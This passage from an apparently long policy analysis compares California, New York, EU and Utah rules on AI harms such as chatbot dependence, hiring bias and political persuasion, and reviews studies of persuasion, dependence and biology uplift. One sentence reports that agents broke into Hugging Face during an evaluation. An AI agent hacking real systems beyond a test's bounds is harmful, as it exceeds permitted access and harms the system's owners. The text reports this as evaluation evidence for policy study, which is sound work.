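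Newsom signed other child-safety bills the same day. AB 1709 bans addictive features such as autoplay on certain platforms for users under 16, and SB 867 imposes a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots. Both deal with particular products, so neither would require a developer to look for harm from its model more generally. The day before, he had signed two bills on independent AI audits, which may make it easier for operators to find qualified auditors.

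### Companion chatbots in New York

New York's AI companion law has protected adults as well as children since 5 November 2025. According to Mondaq, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition combines all three features, the operator of a general assistant that never asks unprompted emotional questions could argue that the law doesn't apply.

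New York's AI companion law requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators must also take reasonable measures to detect suicidal thoughts and refer those users to a crisis service. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. But Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out that the law doesn't require any reports. New Yorkers therefore won't get even the referral counts that California will publish.

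In October 2026, Hochul signed a second law, for minors, that bans unsafe features instead of making companies assess them. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 categories of banned features. For example, a chatbot may not tell a child that it has human emotions, flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or bring up health information that the child gave it in an earlier session. One category covers any further features that the Attorney General adds by regulation. The law applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, except some business and research tools.

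A ban can protect children more directly than an assessment, because a company that removes flattery doesn't have to predict whether flattery would harm a particular 14-year-old. But a ban covers only the dangers that legislators or the Attorney General have already identified. Nobody has to test how often a chatbot breaks the rules, so the state will depend largely on investigations and on complaints from the public, which the Attorney General must accept through a website.

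New York's wording may also be hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories were broad or undefined, and asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, carried by Boston 25 News). For example, a chatbot that tells a student her essay opens well may be flattering her or may be right. California's version is easier to apply here because it covers only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context.

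The law protects some adults indirectly, because a company has to keep the banned features off until it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. An adult who refuses an age check therefore gets the child-safe version. The company can offer every banned feature to adults who pass the check.

Sources give different start dates for this law. The bill text and the Associated Press give 1 January 2027. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reported that it would take effect six months after signing, in late April, and The Paypers gave 1 June 2027. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it later, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act. An agreed delay might explain the later dates, but companies would be safer preparing for January.

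### Hiring and other automated decisions

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's detailed rules on employment discrimination, extended them to automated tools in October 2025. An employer is responsible if a tool it uses discriminates unlawfully, even if no one intended it. The rules don't require employers to test their tools for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did so, how recent and thorough the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep relevant records for four years.

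This gives a careful employer a reason to test, but is less likely to influence one that doubts anyone will sue. The employer can also keep the results private until a court orders it to disclose them.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules do require larger businesses, such as those with more than roughly $27 million in annual revenue, to do a risk assessment before using automated tools for significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or health care. The business must weigh the benefits of that use against its risks to people's privacy. Businesses that were already using a tool when the rules took effect have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

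These rules cover much of what Colorado gave up, but they have two weaknesses as protection against discrimination. They list unlawful discrimination among the effects that a business *may* consider, so a business could concentrate on data security instead. They also cover a tool only if it replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter reads every ranked application and has real authority to overrule the ranking, the employer may not have to assess the tool, even if the recruiter usually agrees with it. Businesses must give the agency some information about their assessments but don't have to publish the assessments.

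#### What happened to New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gets a favorable answer on more of the four questions than any of the other rules. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before its use. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The law doesn't require the tool to pass any particular test, and it doesn't cover other kinds of discrimination, such as by age or disability.

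In practice, few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5 per cent, and notices from 13 telling applicants about a tool.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers largely decide whether their tools meet that test, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an employer with no report could be either exempt or breaking the law.

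The published audits may be misleading as well. Nearly all of them reported ratios above the federal four-fifths mark. Perhaps most tools were fair by this measure, but an employer that got a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply, and the public would never have seen the audit.

Enforcement did little to settle the question. In December 2025 the State Comptroller's office reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. Applicants can't easily complain about a missing audit if they don't know the employer used a tool.

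A duty to assess and publish therefore does little if the company decides whether the duty applies to it and nobody checks. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because computing power and revenue determine which companies it covers. But a large frontier developer still decides which risks are foreseeable and material, so the problem would return if legislators added discrimination to the definition without specifying a test.

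### Whether existing law is enough

A law can make a harm illegal without requiring anyone to look for it. This distinction matters because opponents of broader AI laws often argue that existing law already covers ordinary harms. In the table, "neither" means no assessment duty and no clear liability.

| Harm | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Severe psychological harm to children from companion chatbots | Assessment required from July 2027 | Ban on certain features, then liability |
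| Discrimination in hiring | Assessment required for some tools, but it need not cover discrimination | Audit required in New York City; liability elsewhere |
| Discrimination in housing and lending | As for hiring | Liability |
| Suicide and self-harm among adults using chatbots | Protocol required, then liability | Protocol required, then liability |
| Emotional dependence in adults | Possible liability | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human, then possible liability |
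| Political manipulation without fabricated content | Apparently neither | Apparently neither |

#### Emotional dependence in adults

Suppose a 45-year-old widower talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day. He stops seeing his friends and spends $400 a month on the app. He knows it is an AI and never mentions suicide.

In California, SB 243 would do almost nothing for him. The operator doesn't have to remind him that the chatbot is artificial, because he hasn't been misled about that, and he has given the operator no reason to refer him to a crisis service. In New York, he would be reminded every three hours that the chatbot is artificial, which he already knows. Neither state requires the operator to find out whether its chatbot discourages people like him from seeing their friends.

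A chatbot user could sue for negligence or defective design, but he would have to show that the app caused his isolation. The company would reply that he was lonely before he downloaded it, which is probably true of many of its customers. Unlike the user, the company could get better evidence by comparing users of different versions of the chatbot.

State attorneys general can act for many users at once. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press. If they win, companies will have a stronger reason to examine how their products affect adults. But deception is different from dependence, because a company can be completely honest about a product that people struggle to stop using.

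SB 1119 shows that legislators can write a duty to assess this kind of harm. It requires operators to assess severe emotional harm to children and to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Both protections end when a user turns 18, although the user is unlikely to become much less vulnerable then.

The state has good reason to treat adults differently when it restricts what people can do, because many adults may find a companion chatbot comforting and are entitled to choose one that flatters them. That reason applies much less well to an assessment, since the widower could keep using the app for six hours a day while the company measured how often its heaviest users withdrew from other people.

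#### Political manipulation

Now suppose a popular chatbot consistently describes one party's tax plan more favorably than the other's. Every statement is accurate, but the chatbot leaves out the best arguments for one side. Three million undecided voters ask it about the plans, and the answers change the votes of 1 per cent of them, or 30,000 people.

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is human. That law wouldn't apply here, because the chatbot doesn't pretend to be human. Both states require disclosure for some AI-generated political material, but these rules mainly concern fabricated or altered images, video and audio. California went further in 2024 with two laws on deceptive election content, but a federal judge struck down both in August 2025.

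Lawsuits are unlikely to help either, because the voters have lost no money, suffered no injury, and probably don't know that anything happened. Consumer protection law might apply if the company had promised that its chatbot was politically neutral, but a company can avoid that risk by not making that promise.

A law requiring companies to assess such slant would be difficult to write. Testers could ask a chatbot matching questions about each party and compare the answers, but someone would have to decide what a balanced answer looks like, and the parties would disagree. Making companies report their own judgments on that question would also raise the First Amendment problem in *X Corp.* Requiring them to publish the questions and unedited answers might be safer, because readers could judge the balance themselves.

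## What developers assess without a legal duty, and how well

No law in California or New York requires developers to check their chatbots for political manipulation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list manipulation among the risks they consider. Developers also publish some tests for bias and other social effects, though usually in little detail. The difficulty of measuring these effects doesn't fully explain the lack of detail, because researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are far more precisely than how much chatbots help a novice make a virus.

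### Manipulation in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic published its SB 53 framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control, all close to the statutory definition. On a separate page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic adds harmful manipulation. Either the company widened the framework later or it left this category out of the announcement.

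OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also includes manipulation, according to the software vendor Future AGI. Meta and xAI have published safety policies too, according to a list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but the list shows only that the policies exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not include discrimination or emotional dependence in their lists of risk categories.

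OpenAI's manipulation category is not purely voluntary. OpenAI (2026) says it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet emerging legal requirements in Europe as well as California, and the European code of practice has its own manipulation category. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on severe risks. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* reports that critics raised this change again when the new framework appeared. The category returned thirteen months after its removal, in a document written for regulators, which is a small piece of evidence that legal duties affect what companies say they assess.

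Anthropic also keeps a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), alongside the one the law requires. It has revised the voluntary policy repeatedly, most recently with effect from July. Anthropic argued in its announcement that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition grows. By the same reasoning, a company can still quietly abandon commitments the law doesn't require.

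A developer can also list a risk without testing for it. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and tests models before release to see whether they may have reached a new tier. A model reaches the second weapons tier, for example, if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has set no such tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

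OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because an influence operation needs fake accounts and an audience as well as a persuasive model, and a developer can only look for those accounts once people are using the model. But SB 53 requires OpenAI to assess loss of control and nuclear weapons risks, even though OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. If legislators accept immature tests for loss of control, they can't consistently reject a duty to assess manipulation just because the tests for manipulation are immature.

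It is unclear whether California could hold OpenAI to what it has written about manipulation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but it defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, and most election interference wouldn't qualify. OpenAI could argue that this part of its document is voluntary. The question may not matter yet, because OpenAI has promised so little in that part.

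### How much companies publish about social effects

The best evidence on other harms comes from the reports that developers release with their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 of these reports, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts, along with 248 sources published after a model's release, most of them by outside researchers.

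The researchers scored each source on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source got 0 for not mentioning a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the result. A company that wrote "we check our models for bias" would get 1, or 2 if it added a score on a named benchmark.

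Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The reports companies published at release scored even lower, averaging 0.56. The table gives average scores for four large American developers.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Privacy | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
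| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

All four companies reported something about bias, but OpenAI and Anthropic typically gave no concrete results. Meta averaged 2.75 for its reporting on environmental costs, which raised its overall score considerably.

The gap between developers and outsiders probably looks wider than it is. Reuel and colleagues found outside research by searching for studies of these subjects, so nearly all of it covered them in some detail. They found developers' reports by looking for model releases, and a report got 0 on every subject it didn't mention. It would be fairer to count how many models had any outside bias test. Outsiders mostly study popular American and Chinese models, so obscure models may often have had none.

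The scores also measure how much companies disclose about their tests, not how good the tests are, so a company could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a useless test and a 0 for an excellent one it kept private. The study left out effects that depend on how people use a model, so it can't show whether companies test for emotional dependence or damage to public trust.

#### Why companies leave things out

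Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said such tests often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but played it down because of the political climate. Others blamed staff shortages and a lack of good tests.

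Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but the history of environmental reporting supports the view that missing tests are only part of the problem. Developers' average score on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Measuring electricity use had presumably not become harder, so companies seem to have chosen to report less.

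Privacy is harder to assess. Companies have rarely reported much about it, which Reuel and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of reliable methods for measuring how much personal information a model has memorised. A law requiring privacy results now might therefore produce little of value, whereas companies would be able to provide useful electricity figures almost immediately if required to.

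### Why nobody can yet say whether SB 53 made a difference

One worry is that the narrow definition draws staff and money away from work on other harms. Reuel and colleagues couldn't test this because they finished collecting reports in October 2025, more than two months before SB 53 took effect. No comparable study seems to have covered 2026.

Even if someone repeated the study now, a simple before-and-after comparison would be a poor guide to SB 53's effect, because scores were already rising before the law took effect. The average score across all seven subjects rose from 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 for those released in the third, and the bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09. If SB 53 had taken effect on 1 July 2025, its supporters could have credited it with more than tripling the detail of bias reporting. The averages also rested on only 22 models in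 one quarter and 11 in the other.

Several other things changed at about the time SB 53 took effect. California's first chatbot law took effect in the same month, families were suing OpenAI over suicides, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 opposed state rules on discrimination by AI. If companies published half as many bias scores in 2026, SB 53 might have diverted the staff who run bias tests, but the executive order might also have made companies reluctant to publish the results. If they published more, their lawyers' concern about discrimination suits might explain the increase better than SB 53.

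A better comparison would use the $500 million revenue threshold. Smaller developers don't have to write a framework under SB 53, so researchers could check whether reporting on bias changed more at companies above the threshold than at those below it. They could also check whether reporting on weapons rose at the same companies while reporting on bias fell, as one would expect if the law had diverted effort. These checks would still leave doubt, because only a handful of companies are above the threshold and they also face most of the lawsuits and political pressure. Internal records of how many people worked on each kind of test would help much more, but companies have no duty to release them.

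### Testing the model, its users and society

Some harms are much easier to test for than others before a model is released. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing testing duties according to three layers: capability (the model by itself), human interaction (the people who use it) and systemic impact (society, the economy and the environment).

They illustrate the layers with misinformation. Suppose a chatbot sometimes makes false claims about a vaccine. A capability test would count the false claims. An interaction test would measure how many people believed them after a conversation, which might depend on whether the app displayed a warning. A study of systemic impact would examine whether the chatbot had reduced trust in public health advice across the country. That would depend partly on other institutions, such as news organisations that check facts.

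A good result on one layer doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. The harm a chatbot's errors cause depends partly on how much people trust it, so even one that rarely makes mistakes could mislead many people if they trust it completely.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the available evaluations in October 2023 and found mostly capability tests and few of any other kind. Coverage was patchy even on well-studied subjects. Of the 83 evaluations of stereotyping and similar harms, many looked only at gender, occupation or skin colour, and left out disability, age, religion and social class. Researchers have since run large experiments with users, so evaluation of the middle layer, human interaction, has improved.

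The top layer remains the hardest to assess because societies are complicated, many things change at once, and a developer may not know a model's direct effects until people are using it widely. Forecasts and experience with similar technologies can give early hints. If the law required developers to assess societal harm before release, they would therefore mostly run capability and interaction tests and make some informed guesses about the rest.

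### An experiment on emotional dependence

OpenAI helped run one of the largest interaction tests, though no law required it to. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

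The differences between versions were small. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, users of the engaging voice ended up about 0.11 points lower than people who typed, and users of the neutral voice about 0.07 points lower. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

The result for voices is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, and the voice itself affected usage time. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes typing. If a more engaging voice makes people stay longer, and longer use makes them more dependent, the adjusted result leaves out part of the harm that a developer would want to know about.

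People who used the chatbot most were also lonelier, more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy use, so it may have caused their isolation or resulted from it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so either change might have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

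For regulators, the study's most important limitation is how little participants used the chatbot. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far below the six hours a day that the widower in the earlier example spends talking to a companion chatbot. Neither state requires anyone to assess the harm in that example. Researchers couldn't ethically make lonely people use a chatbot for six hours a day, but they could ask some existing heavy users to cut down or give them a version that encourages breaks.

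A developer can test before release whether a new version makes ordinary users more dependent within a month. It can't learn much in that time about the people most at risk, so it would have to follow them after release.

### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure, since a single conversation can change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

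In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for preparation time, and could win up to £1,000.

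The models shifted opinion more than every human group did. Debaters shifted it by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The models' lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public and 5.9 over canvassers.

The models' advantage over debaters seems to come mainly from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

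In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence. This matters because people's survey answers often don't match what they do with their own money.

#### From changed minds to harm

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on willingness to make a new donation.

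A lasting shift of 1.9 points could matter in a close election, but nobody can convert it directly into votes. The participants were volunteers taking paid surveys, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A real campaign would struggle to hold voters' attention for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is.

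It is also unclear how much personalisation increases AI's persuasiveness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages that AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. If tailoring works, a test that uses the same approach for everyone would understate the danger from a chatbot that has two years of information about its user.

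The experiments also measured how persuasive models can be when instructed to persuade, so they would not detect an unprompted slant like the one in the earlier tax-plan example.

Nor is all persuasion harmful. The most tangible effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found was more money for a children's charity.

A state could avoid having to separate manipulation from persuasion by asking for a narrower measure, such as the share of false claims a model makes when trying to persuade. In the experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether users thought their partner had lied or made things up. If users can't detect false claims, a developer's test is one of the few ways to find them.

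These results weaken OpenAI's case for relying mainly on monitoring. A developer could run a smaller version of the same experiment before releasing a model, then use monitoring to find out who is exploiting the model.

### How uncertain the tests for biological weapons are

Tests for catastrophic risk are also uncertain, so it would be unfair to compare tests for societal harms with perfect measurement. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest and longest trial of whether AI helps beginners with complex laboratory work. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

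One study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the internet and to leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the group without AI to succeed and twice that share of the AI group, so they recruited too few people to detect anything but a very large effect. They calculated that the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

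They combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants with AI still got further through most of the procedures, which suggests some benefit.

This was surprising because leading models already outscored experts on written biology tests. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, the capability tests had indicated a danger that the interaction test could not confirm. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest novices may not have known enough to recognise bad answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

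None of this shows that AI is safe in this respect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case, because models and the tools built around them have improved since the summer of 2025. A determined terrorist might also use them more skilfully than a student with four hours of training.

The trial falls far short of estimating the risk defined in SB 53. To estimate that risk, a developer would also have to judge how many people want to start an epidemic, whether they could get equipment and materials, and how many people would fall ill. Nobody can test any of that in a laboratory, so the highest layer is as speculative for biological weapons as it is for public trust.

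| | Emotional dependence | Persuasion | Laboratory skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Fang and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Participants | 981 | 6,923 | 153 |
| Use of AI | About 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Conversations with a median length of 14 minutes | Up to 39 four-hour sessions |
| Main comparison | Text, neutral voice and engaging voice | AI and human persuaders | AI with the internet, and the internet alone |
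| Result | Small differences between versions | AI ahead of elite debaters by 4.6 points | No clear difference in completing the central tasks |
| Main gap | Very heavy users | Effects on votes | Skilled users and newer models |

The most precise result was for persuasion, mainly because small changes in opinion are common and easy to measure. Participants rarely succeeded in the laboratory, and each needed a bench, materials and weeks of supervision. Résumé tests are even easier to run than persuasion tests because they need no participants.

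Some catastrophic risks are easier to test for than biological ones. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a test can closely resemble a real attack. Agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which left little doubt that they could hack real systems.

Everyone agrees that catastrophic risks are bad, but people disagree about how much a lonely adult should be allowed to depend on a chatbot. Better tests won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about values.

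### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether societal harms are harder to assess by checking whether independent teams that test the same model get similar answers, and whether results from before a model's release predict what happens afterward.

A state could find out by giving five teams early access to one unreleased model. Each team would separately estimate how differently the model scores résumés that are identical except for the name, how much it shifts people's opinions in a conversation, how much more dependent its heaviest users will be after six months, and how much it improves novices' success in a laboratory. All five would publish their estimates before release.

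Six months later, researchers would compare the estimates with what had happened. Employers could supply their selection rates, and the developer could survey consenting users. To check the laboratory estimates without waiting for a biological attack, researchers would have to run a new, larger trial with different novices. The developer would need to share data that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to share.

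If the teams agreed closely about résumés and persuasion but their laboratory estimates differed by a factor of ten, legislators could no longer justify leaving out discrimination or persuasion by saying they are harder to measure than catastrophic risks. The opposite result would support the present definition. The most likely outcome is mixed, with good predictions for résumés and poor ones for heavy users. In that case, a state would do better to require bias tests before release and figures on emotional dependence once people were using the model.

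## What a wider duty looks like in Europe and in other American bills

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess some of the harms that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out, including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. American legislators have mostly not done the same. A Utah bill that covered both catastrophic risk and child safety failed, and the leading federal bill defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does. Depending on its final wording, a federal law could stop the states from widening their own definitions.

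### How the European duty works

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the most capable general-purpose models according to their "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products businesses build on a model. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

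The definition sets no minimum for casualties or financial damage, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. The Act also covers more models, because it presumes a model is capable enough to be covered if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in both American laws. Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

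A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. A provider that doesn't sign it must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It describes manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A foreign campaign that used a chatbot to mislead three million voters would clearly fit this description, but the slanted answers in the earlier tax-plan example fit less well if nobody planned the slant.

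A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. If employers are likely to use a new model to screen job applicants, its provider would work through roughly these steps:

1. It lists risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, public mental health, privacy and democratic processes.
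2. It decides which of these are systemic, using the conditions in the Act's definition and features such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It works out how each systemic risk could come about, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. It reduces any unacceptable risk and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

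A provider could easily exclude hiring bias at the second step by arguing that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, since a cheap résumé-scoring tool can be as biased as a frontier model. The AI Office could answer that a frontier model reaches far more employers, but the provider decides first. Early drafts of the Code put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the drafters later moved it to the open-ended part, where a provider has more room to leave it out.

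### What the European duty has produced

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge the duty by its penalties.

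Outsiders also can't easily tell whether any provider has assessed a societal risk because of the Code. The full reports go to the AI Office, and signatories have to publish summaries only if doing so helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The best public evidence is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly for European regulators. The framework lists manipulation but sets no capability tiers for it, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has measured the risk.

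OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list manipulation, which the Code names, but none lists discrimination or emotional dependence, which the Code leaves to their judgement. They may have considered both in unpublished reports, but the pattern suggests that naming a harm in the law affects companies more than asking them to think broadly.

### Whether breadth has diluted work on severe risks

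Defenders of a narrow scope might expect a wide duty to draw testers away from work on weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's framework gives little sign of this, since it covers the severe risks in much more detail than manipulation. But a framework doesn't show how many people worked on each risk, and a company could run all the same weapons tests less carefully.

Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would make a useful comparison, because the European duty covers them and the two state laws don't. If providers tested these models less thoroughly for weapons risks after August 2025 while doing more work on manipulation and bias, that would be evidence that the wider duty dilutes weapons testing, and continued thorough testing would be evidence against it. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies also test smaller models less in the belief that they are less dangerous.

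The AI Office could learn more by asking each signatory how many staff worked on each risk before and after August 2025. It could keep the same record for its own staff, who might also spend too much time on less severe risks.

### Utah's two plans in one bill

Utah's HB 286 proposed a more limited expansion of the duty. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used the same 10^26 threshold as California and New York and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan, as well as a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that children could foreseeably access.

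This design gives each plan its own subject, so a teenager's dependence on a chatbot can be covered without being defined as "catastrophic." The child protection plan applies only when a developer has a popular product that children might use, so a company that sold a frontier model only to laboratories would not have to write one.

The Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill then died in the Senate, while Keith reports that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it. Both could be true if Fiefia withdrew the bill after it had stalled.

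The administration seems to have objected mainly to a state regulating frontier developers at all, and probably not to the bill's child protection plan. Five weeks later, the White House published a legislative framework that sought to override burdensome state AI laws but accepted that states should keep generally applicable laws protecting children (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). If that was the main objection, the Utah bill's failure is poor evidence that adding a second kind of harm makes a bill fail.

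Connecticut offers slight evidence to the contrary. Its governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Illinois

People usually group Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls it a frontier model safety bill, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists it with the other two as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes". Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the federal bill's two main sponsors.

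That description suggests that Illinois also addresses catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show whether Illinois lists a few more dangers than California and New York do. The frontier laws in those two states cover only catastrophic risk.

### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

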